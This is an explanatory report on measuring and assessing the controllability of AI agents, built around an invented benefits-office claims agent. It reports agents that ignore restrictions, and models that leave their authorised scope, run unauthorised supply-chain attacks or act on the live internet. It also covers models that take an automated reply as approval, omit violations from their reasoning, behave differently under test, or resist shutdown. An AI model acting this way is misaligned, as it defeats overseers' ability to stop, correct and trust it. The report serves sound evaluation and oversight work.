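Soares and colleagues explain why an agent might resist by imagining one that maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number of points. Suppose it gets 10 points for finishing its work and c points for shutting down after someone presses a stop button. If it behaves normally, the chance that someone presses the button is 50%. It could instead hide its mistakes, which costs it one point of the reward for finishing but cuts the chance to 10%. Its expected points are:

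normal behaviour: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c

hiding mistakes: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c

The agent gains by hiding its mistakes whenever c is below 7.75. A very large c creates the opposite problem. If the agent could also give up one point to behave alarmingly and raise the chance of a button press to 90%, it would gain by doing so whenever c is above 10.25. The researchers suggest setting c to the most the agent could get by carrying on, which here is 10. The agent then gains nothing by steering people towards the button or away from it.

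They call this indifference and acknowledge that it does not solve the whole problem. *Human Control* (2023) reviews later attempts and finds no algorithm that makes a system accept correction across plausible toy examples. One attempt, an improved version of indifference, gives the agent a reason to stay ready for a shutdown instruction but not to keep the human properly informed. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions Nayebi's newer framework, which provably satisfies criteria for corrigibility. None of this mathematics applies directly to the claims agent, because a language model has no written utility function in which the provider could set c.

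Another approach makes the agent unsure of its own goals. In the Off-Switch Game, also summarised in *The Oversight Game*, the agent lets a human switch it off only if it is uncertain about its utility function and treats the human's action as evidence about that function. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that such an agent may ignore a shutdown command if its designers described the possible goals wrongly. It adds that a shutdown button is for cases where every other assurance has failed, including an agent that ignores its operators, which would mean that a stop control that works only when the agent agrees with it does not serve its purpose.

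*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) loosens the original requirements. It replaces the button with any request to shut down, and lets the right response depend on the circumstances. In the benefits office, for example, an agent that has just cancelled a payment may need to restore it before stopping. The paper also drops the rule that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

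### Human oversight

ISO/IEC describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. A caseworker who can watch the agent open the wrong file but cannot intervene is not overseeing it. An office can also have controllability without oversight, for example if the agent has a working stop button but nobody is assigned to use it.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control from oversight mainly by timing and level. Control is operational, happens before or during the system's work, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens at the level of policy and governance, or after the event, and it detects failures, corrects them or gives people an incentive to avoid them. For example, holding a letter is a form of control, and reviewing 100 refusals each month is a form of oversight. They add that oversight meant to prevent failures has to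 work through some form of control.

Manheim and Homewood use "oversight" more narrowly than the EU AI Act, which includes the stop button under human oversight. An auditor working under the Act can keep the legal term and still record the two activities separately. For each method, Manheim and Homewood would have the office write down when it applies, which risk it addresses, what the humans do, what conditions it needs, how it can fail and when someone will review it. One condition for the "hold" button would be that a caseworker sees the alert before the letter goes out. The method could fail if she gets so many alerts that she stops reading them.

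### User controllability

ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) treats user controllability as part of usability and measures it by how appropriately and promptly a user can intervene while an AI system is working. According to the specification on controllability, user controllability emphasises the interface, while controllability is more about the functions behind it. An agent with a reliable stop function placed under six menus is controllable in principle but has poor user controllability.

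The quality model has a separate term, intervenability, for the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. Controllability and intervenability are both matters of degree and depend on time, which makes them more useful to an auditor than a yes or no. If two offices both have a working stop button, the one whose caseworkers can stop 60% of wrong letters before dispatch can prevent more harm than the one whose caseworkers can stop 10%.

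The vocabulary is gradually becoming more consistent. *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), a draft revision from the European standards committee CEN, keeps the same definition of user controllability but adopts the terms "controller" and "control point" and refers readers to TS 8200. Consultation on the draft closed in March 2026.

### "Controllability" of written reasoning

Some researchers use the same word for a property that could make an agent harder to oversee. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, study "chain-of-thought controllability", a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. They test it by telling a model, for example, to reason in capital letters or leave out a certain word.

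Controllability here means the model's ability to control its own reasoning. A model that is good at this might be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of the text that monitors read. Van Deventer and colleagues found that the ability to leave things out was often associated with reasoning that was less useful to monitors, but the ability to add things or change the style was more often associated with reasoning that was more useful. An auditor who reads that a model has "low controllability" should therefore check which kind the developer measured. The result may be good news, but it does not show whether a caseworker can stop the agent.

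### The argument that controllability belongs to the agent

Whether controllability is a property of the agent is disputed, and the answer depends on what counts as part of the agent. Here "the agent" means the model acting on its instructions, excluding the stop controls in the harness and the people who use them. The argument that controllability belongs to the agent has four premises.

1. Suppose the office replaces one agent with another and keeps the same harness, stop controls and caseworker. If the caseworker can redirect the first agent but not the second, the difference must lie in the agents.
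2. Agents can fail in this way. Li and colleagues observed agents that acknowledged a restriction and then kept working towards the forbidden goal.
3. External controls become less dependable as agents become more capable. Soares and colleagues point out that a capable enough agent could consider disabling the shutdown code, persuading people not to press the button, or building another agent without one.
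4. If the success of an intervention depends on the agent's response, and no external control can make up for a bad one, then controllability is at bottom a property of the agent.

*Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claims that a highly advanced autonomous system may be difficult to shut down or modify without its cooperation, which is close to the third premise. Treating controllability as a property of the agent is also convenient, because one test by the provider would then serve every office.

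The first premise is sound, but it doesn't establish that controllability is a property of the agent. The office could also keep the agent and replace the harness. If the caseworker can stop the letter with one harness and not with the other, the same reasoning would make controllability a property of the harness. Swapping parts shows that each part contributes to the result, not that controllability is a property of one part alone.

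The third premise is truer of some agents than others. An agent with four tools and no other access to the office's network has few ways to get around a stop control. But the risk is no longer hypothetical, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were supposed to be isolated.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because some interventions work without the agent responding. If the harness blocks an outgoing letter, the letter stays in the office whatever the model writes next.

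### The argument that it belongs to the whole arrangement

The rival view is that only the agent, harness and controller together can be controllable. Manheim and Homewood compare two drawings of the same factory, one showing an automated production line and a human quality inspector as separate parts, and the other showing them as a single system. The choice of drawing is a management decision, but they argue that if an external system controls the output, an evaluator should assess both systems together.

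They also cite a basic result of control theory, that controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. Neither depends entirely on the agent. The benefits office has to know what the agent can do, and the harness has to send the caseworker accurate information about what the agent is doing.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the controller instead, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The caseworker may be in control of one letter while the office has lost control of its error rate, and the provider may control an update that neither knows about.

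On their account, being in control requires four things. The office must be able to set and change its goals. It needs a working loop in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which one caseworker facing 500 letters an hour does not have. The goals of its subsystems must also be sufficiently aligned with its own. The agent is one of those subsystems, so its willingness to accept correction still matters, but only as part of the fourth requirement.

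*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) defines controllability most broadly. Its "human controllability" includes operators' awareness of the situation, understandable interfaces, the authority to make final decisions, regulation and audit trails. This covers nearly everything a well-run office does, so an office found to have poor controllability would learn very little about what to fix.

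The arrangement view also makes it harder to decide who is accountable when an agent ignores instructions. If controllability exists only once the office has installed the agent and trained its staff, the provider can blame the office's harness settings, and the office can blame the agent.

### What ISO/IEC leaves open

Both sides can cite the ISO/IEC specification. It calls controllability a property "of an AI system", but it also treats an AI system with controllability functions as a system of systems. One system realises the AI, and the other, which the specification classes as an external agent, realises controllability.

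On a strict reading, part of what makes the claims agent controllable is outside the AI component. The specification's general definition of a system makes this less clear, because under a note to that definition, a complete system includes the personnel needed to operate it. The caseworker would then be part of the system, although as its controller she has to be external to it.

The most sensible interpretation is that controllability is a property of the AI combined with the control functions built around it, excluding the controller. Without control functions, a controller has nowhere to apply an instruction. For the claims agent, this combination covers more than the model but less than the whole office, and it is roughly what the provider sells, since the provider usually supplies the harness with the model.

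### Agents that yield and agents that resist

The two views give different answers when a cooperative agent has bad controls or an uncooperative one has good controls. Suppose in each case that the caseworker sees the wrong file on her screen while the letter is still a draft. A working stop control is built into the harness and does not depend on the model's cooperation. "Resists" covers everything from losing track of an instruction to evading it, and implies no motive.

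| Case | Can she stop the letter? | Can she send the agent back for the right file? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields, stop control works | Yes, through the harness or by telling the agent | Yes |
| Agent yields, no working stop control | Only if a message reaches the agent in time | Only if a message reaches the agent in time |
| Agent resists, stop control works | Yes, unless the agent can get round the control | No, so she has to finish the claim herself or start again |
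| Agent resists, no working stop control | No | No |

The two views agree on the first and last rows. In the first, the office has two independent ways to stop the letter. In the last, the caseworker can only watch, and the system is out of control in the ISO/IEC sense.

In the second row, the agent would stop if anyone asked it to. But if the harness delivers new messages only between runs, nobody can ask during the run, and the letter goes out. On the agent view, this agent is still controllable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates a system's willingness to be shut down from the shutdown procedure, which that willingness does not provide. When a safe shutdown procedure is ready to execute, a corrigible system will not work against its operators to prevent it.

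The agent view also fits the third row poorly. When the caseworker presses the button, the harness stops executing the agent's actions, and the letter stays where it is. The arrangement is controllable in the sense that she can stop the agent's actions, but it would fail Li and colleagues' definition because she cannot redirect the agent. Soares and colleagues also think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a capable agent may find a gap that its designers missed. Their warning should carry more weight for a very capable agent with broad access than for a narrow agent in a small office, where a sound stop control is much better than none.

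### One model in two harnesses

Suppose two offices use the same model. The first office's harness checks for a stop signal before every tool call and holds outgoing letters for an hour. The second office's harness sends each letter as soon as the model has written it. If a caseworker notices the wrong file three minutes after the agent drafts the letter, the first office can still stop it, but the second has already sent it.

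Since the model is identical, the difference in controllability cannot come from the model. A defender of the agent view could reply that the provider's product includes the harness, so these are two different agents. That is a reasonable use of the word, and it matches how an office buys the software. It also concedes the point at issue, because assessing the model alone would then not assess the agent.

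Adding software around a model does not always help much, though. Li and colleagues compared an agent with and without added safety modules and found only a modest improvement. They attribute this to safeguards that react to single steps, and propose a control layer that every tool call must pass through. This layer is a design target that nobody has yet fully built. It would use the harness to fix a failure that looks at first like the agent's.

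### A sound control and a sleeping operator

In the last case, the agent would obey a command to stop and the stop control works, but the letter still goes out because the screen shows the wrong file and the caseworker is asleep.

Under the ISO/IEC definition, the system is still controllable because it would have allowed her to intervene. The widest version of the arrangement view implies that it is not, since she was unaware of the situation. Controllability would then disappear when she fell asleep and return when she woke, and no auditor could certify a property that changes whenever her attention lapses. It is better to say that the office had a controllable system and failed to oversee it.

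The provider is still partly responsible. Sleep is an extreme case of more ordinary failures of human control, among which Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, boredom, loss of skill and slow detection. A provider can predict all of them. If letters go out after an hour unless somebody objects, a sleeping caseworker means a wrongful refusal, but if they go out only after somebody approves, it means a delay. The operator, the agent and the button are the same in both cases, but the second design leaves the system in a safe state when she fails.

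A change of use can leave a system without a human backup, just as a sleeping operator can. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over if a sensor fails. If the owner starts using the car to transport children, no passenger can take over, even though the car itself has not changed. The benefits office would have the same problem if it let an agent designed to work under supervision during office hours run overnight.

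### Halting without the agent's cooperation

A claims agent acts through its tools, so the harness can halt it by refusing to execute any more tool calls. The model may keep producing text, but it can no longer send letters. The provider can rely on this only if the agent has no other way to act. For example, the agent must not hold a password to the mail system, and it must not have started a process or handed part of the job to another agent that the harness does not control. Someone also has to decide to halt the agent, and the agent could influence that decision by showing the caseworker a misleading summary.

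Redirecting is different because the harness can deliver an instruction but cannot make the model act on it. The claims agent might read the right file and still not change its answer, as happened with one of the medical agents that Turk tested.

| Intervention | What the harness can do by itself | What still depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | Stop executing tool calls | Whether it has another way to act |
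| Override | Record the caseworker's decision in place of the agent's | Little, if the harness also stops the agent from reversing it |
| Constrain | Withdraw permission to send refusals | Whether it looks for the same result through its remaining tools |
| Redirect | Deliver the instruction and the right file | Whether it takes them into account |

The division is imperfect, because the caseworker can often get the effect of redirecting the agent by halting the run, attaching the right file and starting again. That only requires the agent to process an ordinary claim competently, which is much less demanding than accepting correction halfway through. Restarting works well for a claim that takes two minutes, but less well when the agent has spent three days reconstructing someone's employment history.

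Halting an agent partway through a task can require some help from the agent. Transactions in the harness cover only the cases the provider foresaw. In other cases, the caseworker will have much less to sort out if the agent can explain how far it got and undo its last steps.

### What this means for a rating

A single controllability rating would mix separate abilities together. Suppose an agent always halts when told to but takes up a new instruction only half the time. An average score of 75% would understate its controllability for an office that only needs to hold letters, and dangerously overstate it for one that needs to correct long investigations while they are running.

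A provider could instead report the four interventions separately and name the harness and model versions for each. To check that halting does not depend on the model's compliance, it could replace the model with a test program that keeps trying to send the letter after the stop signal. If the harness blocks every route available to that program, the result should apply to other models with the same access, although a more capable model might find a route that the test missed. A result for redirecting would apply to other models much less reliably, because a new model might respond differently to the same instruction, so the provider would have to repeat that test whenever the model changed.

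Only the results for redirecting come close to rating the agent itself, and they also depend on how the harness presents the caseworker's instruction to the model. The results for halting describe the product. Neither set of results covers the office's staffing, so the provider should state the staffing it assumed, such as a trained caseworker who sees each alert within ten minutes. An office whose only caseworker leaves at five o'clock could then see that the rating does not apply to it after that time.

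## How controllability can be measured

A provider that wants to publish separate results for halting and redirecting the claims agent needs tests that show the agent stopped or changed course because someone told it to. Agents also stop when they crash, run out of time or finish early, so a count of stopped runs is weak evidence that the agent obeys instructions to stop.

### What a valid test needs

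The provider should first define the control signal's wording, who sends it, when it arrives and what the agent must do in response. For example, the caseworker's account might send "hold this letter" just after the agent opens the earnings file. The agent's instructions should also state that a hold takes priority over finishing the claim. Otherwise, an agent told to clear the queue by noon may carry on because nobody told it which instruction mattered more.

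The test also needs a matched condition, in which the same agent processes the same claims without a hold. If 3% of letters fail to go out without a hold, that 3% should not be counted as the hold's effect. A neutral message sent at the same point in the task, such as a note that the office closes at five, makes a better comparison than no message, because any interruption might disrupt the agent's work.

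The provider should check the outcome in the mail and payment systems, not in the agent's replies. An agent that answers "I have stopped" and then sends the letter has failed. The provider should also run each condition many times, because an agent can behave differently from run to run.

Finally, the provider has to describe the harness, and preferably test two versions of it. If the harness only passes a hold to the model as a message, the test measures how the agent itself responds, whereas a harness that blocks outgoing mail as soon as the hold arrives makes it a test of the product.

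### A test of the claims agent

Suppose the provider prepares 200 invented claims and runs each one twice, once with a hold and once with a neutral message, in the harness that only passes messages on. The results might look like this:

| Figure | With a hold | With a neutral message |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which no letter went out | 184 of 200 (92%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Median delay before the agent stopped | 5 seconds | Not applicable |
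| Actions completed after the signal | 49 look-ups, 16 letters, 5 payment changes | Not applicable |
| Correct decisions | Not applicable | 186 of 200 (93%) |

The hold raised the share of runs without a letter by 89 percentage points, so the agent clearly responds to it. But in up to five runs, the agent may have held the letter and still cut off somebody's payments, which the 92% figure does not measure.

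To find out whether the stop function has made the agent less useful, the provider needs the same agent's score without it. If the agent without the function decided 188 of the 200 claims correctly, the function has lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and chance could explain the difference.

The provider should also vary when the hold arrives. Suppose 50 of the holds arrived just before the letter was due to be sent, and all 16 failures were among them. The agent then obeyed every early hold but only 68% of the late ones. An office whose caseworkers usually notice mistakes in the finished draft should plan on the agent obeying 68% of their holds.

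Another useful check is to put the words "hold this letter" in a document from the claimant's former employer. The agent should ignore them because the employer is not a controller. An agent that halts whenever it reads the word "hold" would do very well in the main test, but it would let anyone who wrote to the office freeze a claim.

To measure how well an agent can be redirected, the provider has a caseworker send it back for the right file, then compares its decisions with those of an agent that had the right file from the start. If redirected runs are correct 70% of the time and fresh runs 93%, the office should restart claims instead of correcting them halfway.

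### What ControlBench measures

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, ControlBench, to go with their strict definition of controllability. It has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six risk categories, such as evading compliance rules or gathering information about internal systems. Each task has an objective, a restriction or other control condition, a forbidden behaviour and a criterion for judging the result. The failure-to-yield rate is the share of tasks in which the agent materially advances the forbidden behaviour despite the restriction.

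The researchers tested OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its failure-to-yield rate was 0.63 without added safeguards, 0.58 with publicly available safety skills (extra instructions loaded into the agent), and 0.59 with software that learns and selects such skills automatically. For gathering internal information, the rate was at least 0.90 in all three settings.

The researchers conclude that the added safeguards help only marginally, and even this small benefit is uncertain. If the three results came from independent samples of 900, the 95% interval for the fall from 0.63 to 0.58 would be about 0.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and chance could explain the fall to 0.59. All three settings used the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more precise. But the agent without safeguards also ran on different infrastructure, with 15 minutes per session instead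 of 10 and up to eight retries instead of five. The extra time and retries may have given it more opportunities to do harm.

A larger problem is that ControlBench seems mostly to measure whether an agent refuses harmful tasks. The researchers give the agent each task at the start, and no controller steps in during the run. The examples printed in the paper show harmful requests but no separate instruction from a controller. The grader, another language model, marks whether the agent's behaviour was harmful but does not separately mark whether it obeyed the control condition. An agent that refuses every harmful request would therefore get a perfect score without yielding to anybody, while one that willingly starts harmful tasks but stops as soon as a caseworker objects could score very badly.

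Li and colleagues saw agents acknowledge a restriction and then violate it, which is closer to a failure of control. But they did not run the tasks without the restrictions, so the effect of the restrictions is unknown. The restrictions prevented about a third of the violations if the agent would otherwise have done the forbidden thing in 95% of the tasks, but almost none if it would have done so in 64%. ControlBench also does not measure ordinary usefulness, although the researchers' own definition requires it.

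The 0.63 figure is therefore a result for one model in one harness, and the comparison between settings measures the effect of additions to that harness. The figure is reasonable evidence that written safety instructions do not reliably restrain this agent, but it does not show how often the agent would ignore a stop command.

### The Control Quality Score

ControlBench tests an agent before release, whereas *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) proposes measuring control continuously while agents are working. The paper is about military agents, but most of its measures could apply to a benefits office. Its Control Quality Score is the lowest of six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

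| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment | What the operator meant and how the agent understood it | 0.90 |
| Correction impact | How much a correction changed the agent's behaviour and how much it should have | 0.80 |
| Epistemic alignment | How confident the agent and the operator are in the same key judgements | 0.85 |
| Irreversibility remaining | The unused part of the agent's allowance for actions that nobody can undo | 0.60 |
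| Synchronisation freshness | The time since the operator last confirmed the agent's state and the longest time allowed | 0.95 |
| Swarm coherence | The number of agents that respond correctly and follow their orders, and the total number | 0.50 |

In this example the score, which is the lowest of the six measures, is 0.50, while their average is 0.77. The difference matters because Sahoo uses the score to limit what the agents may do. Between 0.4 and 0.6 they may take only reversible actions, and between 0.6 and 0.8 they carry on under closer monitoring. If the office had ten agents and five had stopped responding properly, all ten could keep sending refusals if the score were the average, but not if it were the lowest measure.

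Using the lowest value as the overall score makes sense when no strength can make up for a weakness. A perfectly up-to-date screen does not help a caseworker whose corrections have no effect. But this method requires 0.5 to be equally worrying on every measure, and Sahoo's thresholds imply that it is not. An agent that has used 45% of its allowance for irreversible actions gets 0.55 for that measure, which caps its overall score at 0.55 and limits it to reversible actions. The office would be restricting the agent for using its allowance as planned, even though the alert for that measure does not go off until it falls below 0.3.

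Sahoo's worked scenario has a similar problem. One of eight surveillance drones carries out only 40% of a correction. The paper converts this to 0.67, apparently by dividing by a target of 0.6, which leaves the measure above its alert threshold of 0.6. Elsewhere in the scenario, the paper enters correction ratios of 0.92 and 0.88 into the score unchanged, which implies a target of 1. With that target throughout, the overall score when the correction failed would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58.

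The drones and all their readings are invented, and Sahoo has not tested the score on a real system. The paper lists calibrating the six measures against real agents as future work. The score also depends on more than the agent's behaviour. If a caseworker misses a scheduled check, synchronisation freshness falls even though the agent is behaving as before. That is useful for running an office, but a provider could not report the score as a property of its product.

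### How often agents leave their authorised scope

Evaluators have much better data on the related question of whether agents respect limits set in advance. Tests of this measure whether an agent can be constrained, because nobody intervenes during the run.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how often models cheat in cybersecurity tests where they search a simulated system for a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to take a shortcut to its goal. Every model tested cheated in some runs. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model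 the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

AISI found the violations with an automated monitor that may have missed some, so it treats the rates as lower bounds. More capable models did not consistently have higher or lower violation rates, and AISI infers that the way developers train a model strongly affects its rate. The tasks also matter. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. A benefits agent might similarly look for forbidden workarounds when a missing record makes a claim impossible to finish.

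On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

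These rates depend heavily on the test conditions. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model had no internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI also tried instructions that limited the test to certain local systems, but Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

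Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The vague reply therefore contributed to the result, since a controller could have refused. To test controllability, an evaluator would answer "no" in half of the runs where Astra asked and count the attacks that followed. If Astra usually accepted the refusal, it might be easier to control than a model that attacks less often but never asks, provided that somebody is there to answer.

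The size of the gap between the models is also uncertain. Both percentages would fit samples of 48 runs, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol, although larger samples could give the same figures. If each model had 48 runs, the interval for the difference would extend from about 8 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.5, which recorded no attacks, could still have a true attack rate of about 6%, the same as Sol's observed rate.

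OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

Both findings could be true. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anybody, but AISI's test used a situation that had led to trouble before. AISI's figure counts only completed attacks, so it depends on both willingness and skill. Sol might have tried as often as Astra and failed more. For a benefits office, OpenAI's test looks more like ordinary work, while AISI's is better evidence of what happens when the agent gets stuck. OpenAI also has an interest in the result because it sells the model.

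An incident in July shows similar behaviour outside a simulation. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test connected to the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Counting runs is better than counting actions here because a model that has left its scope once may take several further actions as part of the same plan.

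The difference suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour under those conditions, although the samples are small. The harness determined who was exposed to the consequences, since the same behaviour in a sealed simulation would have affected no one.

### A command to stop

None of these rates measures how often an agent stops when a controller tells it to. In the July incident, AISI terminated all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. That figure measures the response of AISI's staff and equipment rather than the agent's, because ending a run from outside does not require the agent to comply.

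An hour may be good for a research institute but slow for a benefits office, where an agent that sends one letter a minute would send 60. The hour also leaves out the time taken to notice the problem. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes AISI's technical report as dating the activity from 25 to 28 July. An office should therefore report both the delay from the first wrong action to the alert and the delay from the alert to the stop.

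A provider could test whether the agent itself complies with a shutdown by interrupting it partway through a claim and checking whether it finishes the work anyway or interferes with the stop. The provider could place a harmless copy of the stop setting within the agent's reach, tell the agent that the system will shut down after the current step, and count the runs in which the agent changes the setting.

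The matched condition, in which no shutdown is announced, is especially important because agents sometimes alter files for innocent reasons. If the agent changes the setting in 8% of runs with an announced shutdown and 7% without one, it is probably just careless with files. If the rates are 8% and 0%, the announcement seems to provoke the change. The provider would not have to settle whether the agent "wants" to survive in either case, and either result would be a good reason to keep the real setting out of the agent's reach.

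The instructions for a shutdown test need the same care as those for a hold. An agent told to finish every claim whatever happens, and then told that it will shut down, has conflicting orders. A provider could run the test with and without an explicit statement that the shutdown takes priority. If the statement removes most of the failures, the provider can fix much of the problem in the harness. If the failures continue, the fault lies mainly in how the model responds to authority.

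### Agents that recognise the test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose the claims agent recognises 40% of the test claims as artificial and obeys every hold on those, but obeys only 80% of holds on claims it takes to be real. The test will show 88% compliance, although the agent will obey only 80% of holds on real claims at the office.

Hiding a test from the agent is difficult. In April, AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history, despite some countermeasures. AISI lists awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results for Astra.

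Evaluators can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test. OpenAI counts how often Astra reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it, but stresses that this covers only what the model writes down. It also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. AISI found that models often left their out-of-scope actions out of their reasoning. Written reasoning that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model did not notice one.

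A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour look worse. According to the report Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 understood that it was acting against real people in July. A model that mistakes the real world for an exercise may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Since the error can go in either direction, an auditor cannot correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount.

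The benefits office can make its tests more realistic by replaying old claims, with names changed, in a copy of its own system. Sahoo suggests going further with control probes, which are small, harmless corrections sent during normal work and indistinguishable from routine commands. For example, the harness could instruct the agent to hold a finished letter for two minutes and then release it. Twenty probes a week would give the office about 1,000 results a year from real conditions, with almost no disruption to claimants.

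Sahoo expects that an agent becoming resistant to correction will ignore minor corrections before major ones, but offers no evidence for this. An agent might accept every two-minute delay and still resist a caseworker who wants to reverse its decision. Probes are therefore best for detecting broken connections and gradual changes after an update.

### Training to the test

A provider can also improve its test results without making the agent more controllable. If it trains the agent on thousands of examples of "hold this letter", the agent may learn to respond to that phrase rather than to obey the caseworker. She is more likely to type "wait, that's the wrong Maria", and a test that uses only the official phrase will not show whether the agent obeys that.

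In one part of ControlBench, the software that selected skills automatically also learned new ones from earlier tasks, in batches of eight, and applied them to later tasks. Its rate of 0.59 therefore includes any benefit from practising on the benchmark. That benefit seems to have been very small, but in another benchmark such practice could make an agent look much safer than it would be on unfamiliar tasks.

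Evaluators usually protect a test by keeping part of it from the people who train the agent. In OpenAI's fixed tests of resistance to malicious prompts, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that the company had not used to produce training data. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. An auditor should ask the provider of the claims agent for the same information, and write some of the holds herself.

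Past incidents are a good source of test cases, and AISI says they were valuable in its September evaluation. But developers can also train their models against these incidents. AISI says a full assessment must also find failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an open technical question.

### Failures too rare to see

Small tests easily miss rare failures. In AISI's July incident, all of Sol's unauthorised actions came from one of 35 runs. If Sol's true rate is one run in 35, a test of 20 runs would have a 56% chance of finding no unauthorised actions.

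Even if the claims agent obeys all 300 holds in testing, an office that issues 500 holds a year could still send about five wrong letters a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, and a wrongly cancelled payment deserves a stricter limit than a badly worded letter.

Running a few thousand more tests is cheap for a claim that takes two minutes, but not for longer work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a test in which models attacked a well-defended simulated company network. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 300 such runs would cost roughly $50,000.

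Evaluators can save money by starting the agent close to the failure. When AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research, it started some runs with reasoning and actions that began a sabotage attempt, and observed whether the model continued. For the claims agent, the provider could prepare a trace in which the agent has already ignored one hold and is about to send the letter, then issue a second hold.

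This produces many examples of a situation that might otherwise arise once in 1,000 runs. It does not measure how often the agent gets into that situation, so the provider has to estimate that rate separately. If the agent ignores the first hold in 1% of runs and the second in half of those, about one letter in 200 will go out despite two holds.

### From the test to the office

A result from the provider's laboratory may not hold in the benefits office. AISI tested Astra with the model's classifiers off, so its rates probably overstate the risk from the standard product. The rates also come from hacking tasks, so 29.2% is not an estimate of the chance that a claims agent built on Astra will ignore a caseworker. They do show that a current model sometimes goes ahead despite a written limit, which is a good reason to test whether the claims agent obeys its limits too.

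Mistakes in the test setup can also distort a result. In the simulated company network, a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A provider could make an agent look easier to control than it is by testing holds on a machine with no other work to do. In a busy office, the same hold might wait in a queue for 30 seconds while the letter goes out.

New versions are another difficulty. AISI published its scope results for GPT-6 Astra in September, and by early December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the company network. The new version solved that test in about a third of the time. When the model changes, the provider should therefore repeat the tests of both the harness and the model's response.

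The office can check part of this itself when it installs the agent. If its caseworkers issue 30 holds on invented claims, using the real screens at a busy time of day, they have about a 96% chance of exposing a fault that affects one hold in ten. They would probably miss a fault that affects one in 500, so the office still depends on the provider's larger test to find faults that rare.

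## Whether regulators will assess controllability directly

Suppose the provider of the claims agent can show that the agent obeyed 184 of 200 holds. A regulator could set a pass mark and bar any agent that scores below it from the market. It could instead disregard the provider's figure and require each benefits office to show that its caseworkers can stop the agent installed there. Or it could require each office to supervise the agent without requiring any measurement.

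| Outcome | What the regulator examines | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The provider's product | A score below the pass mark |
| On-site test | The agent, stop controls and staff at one office | A caseworker cannot stop or redirect a test claim |
| Operator duty | The office's conduct | Nobody competent was in charge, or nobody acted on a known risk |

The EU AI Act already includes the operator duty, although the duty will not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether regulators will add a rating or an on-site test. Like any test of controllability, a rating would have to specify the versions of both the model and the harness.

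### The case for a rating

The argument for rating controllability rests on four claims, each open to dispute. First, a regulator has to decide whether an agent may go on sale before the agent has harmed anybody, so the regulator needs something it can test before release. Second, agents in the same harness differ in how readily they yield to a controller, and evaluators can measure the difference. Third, the law can accommodate such a test. Fourth, limits on the agent's access, duties on the office and liability after the event leave too much risk uncovered.

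### Testing before release

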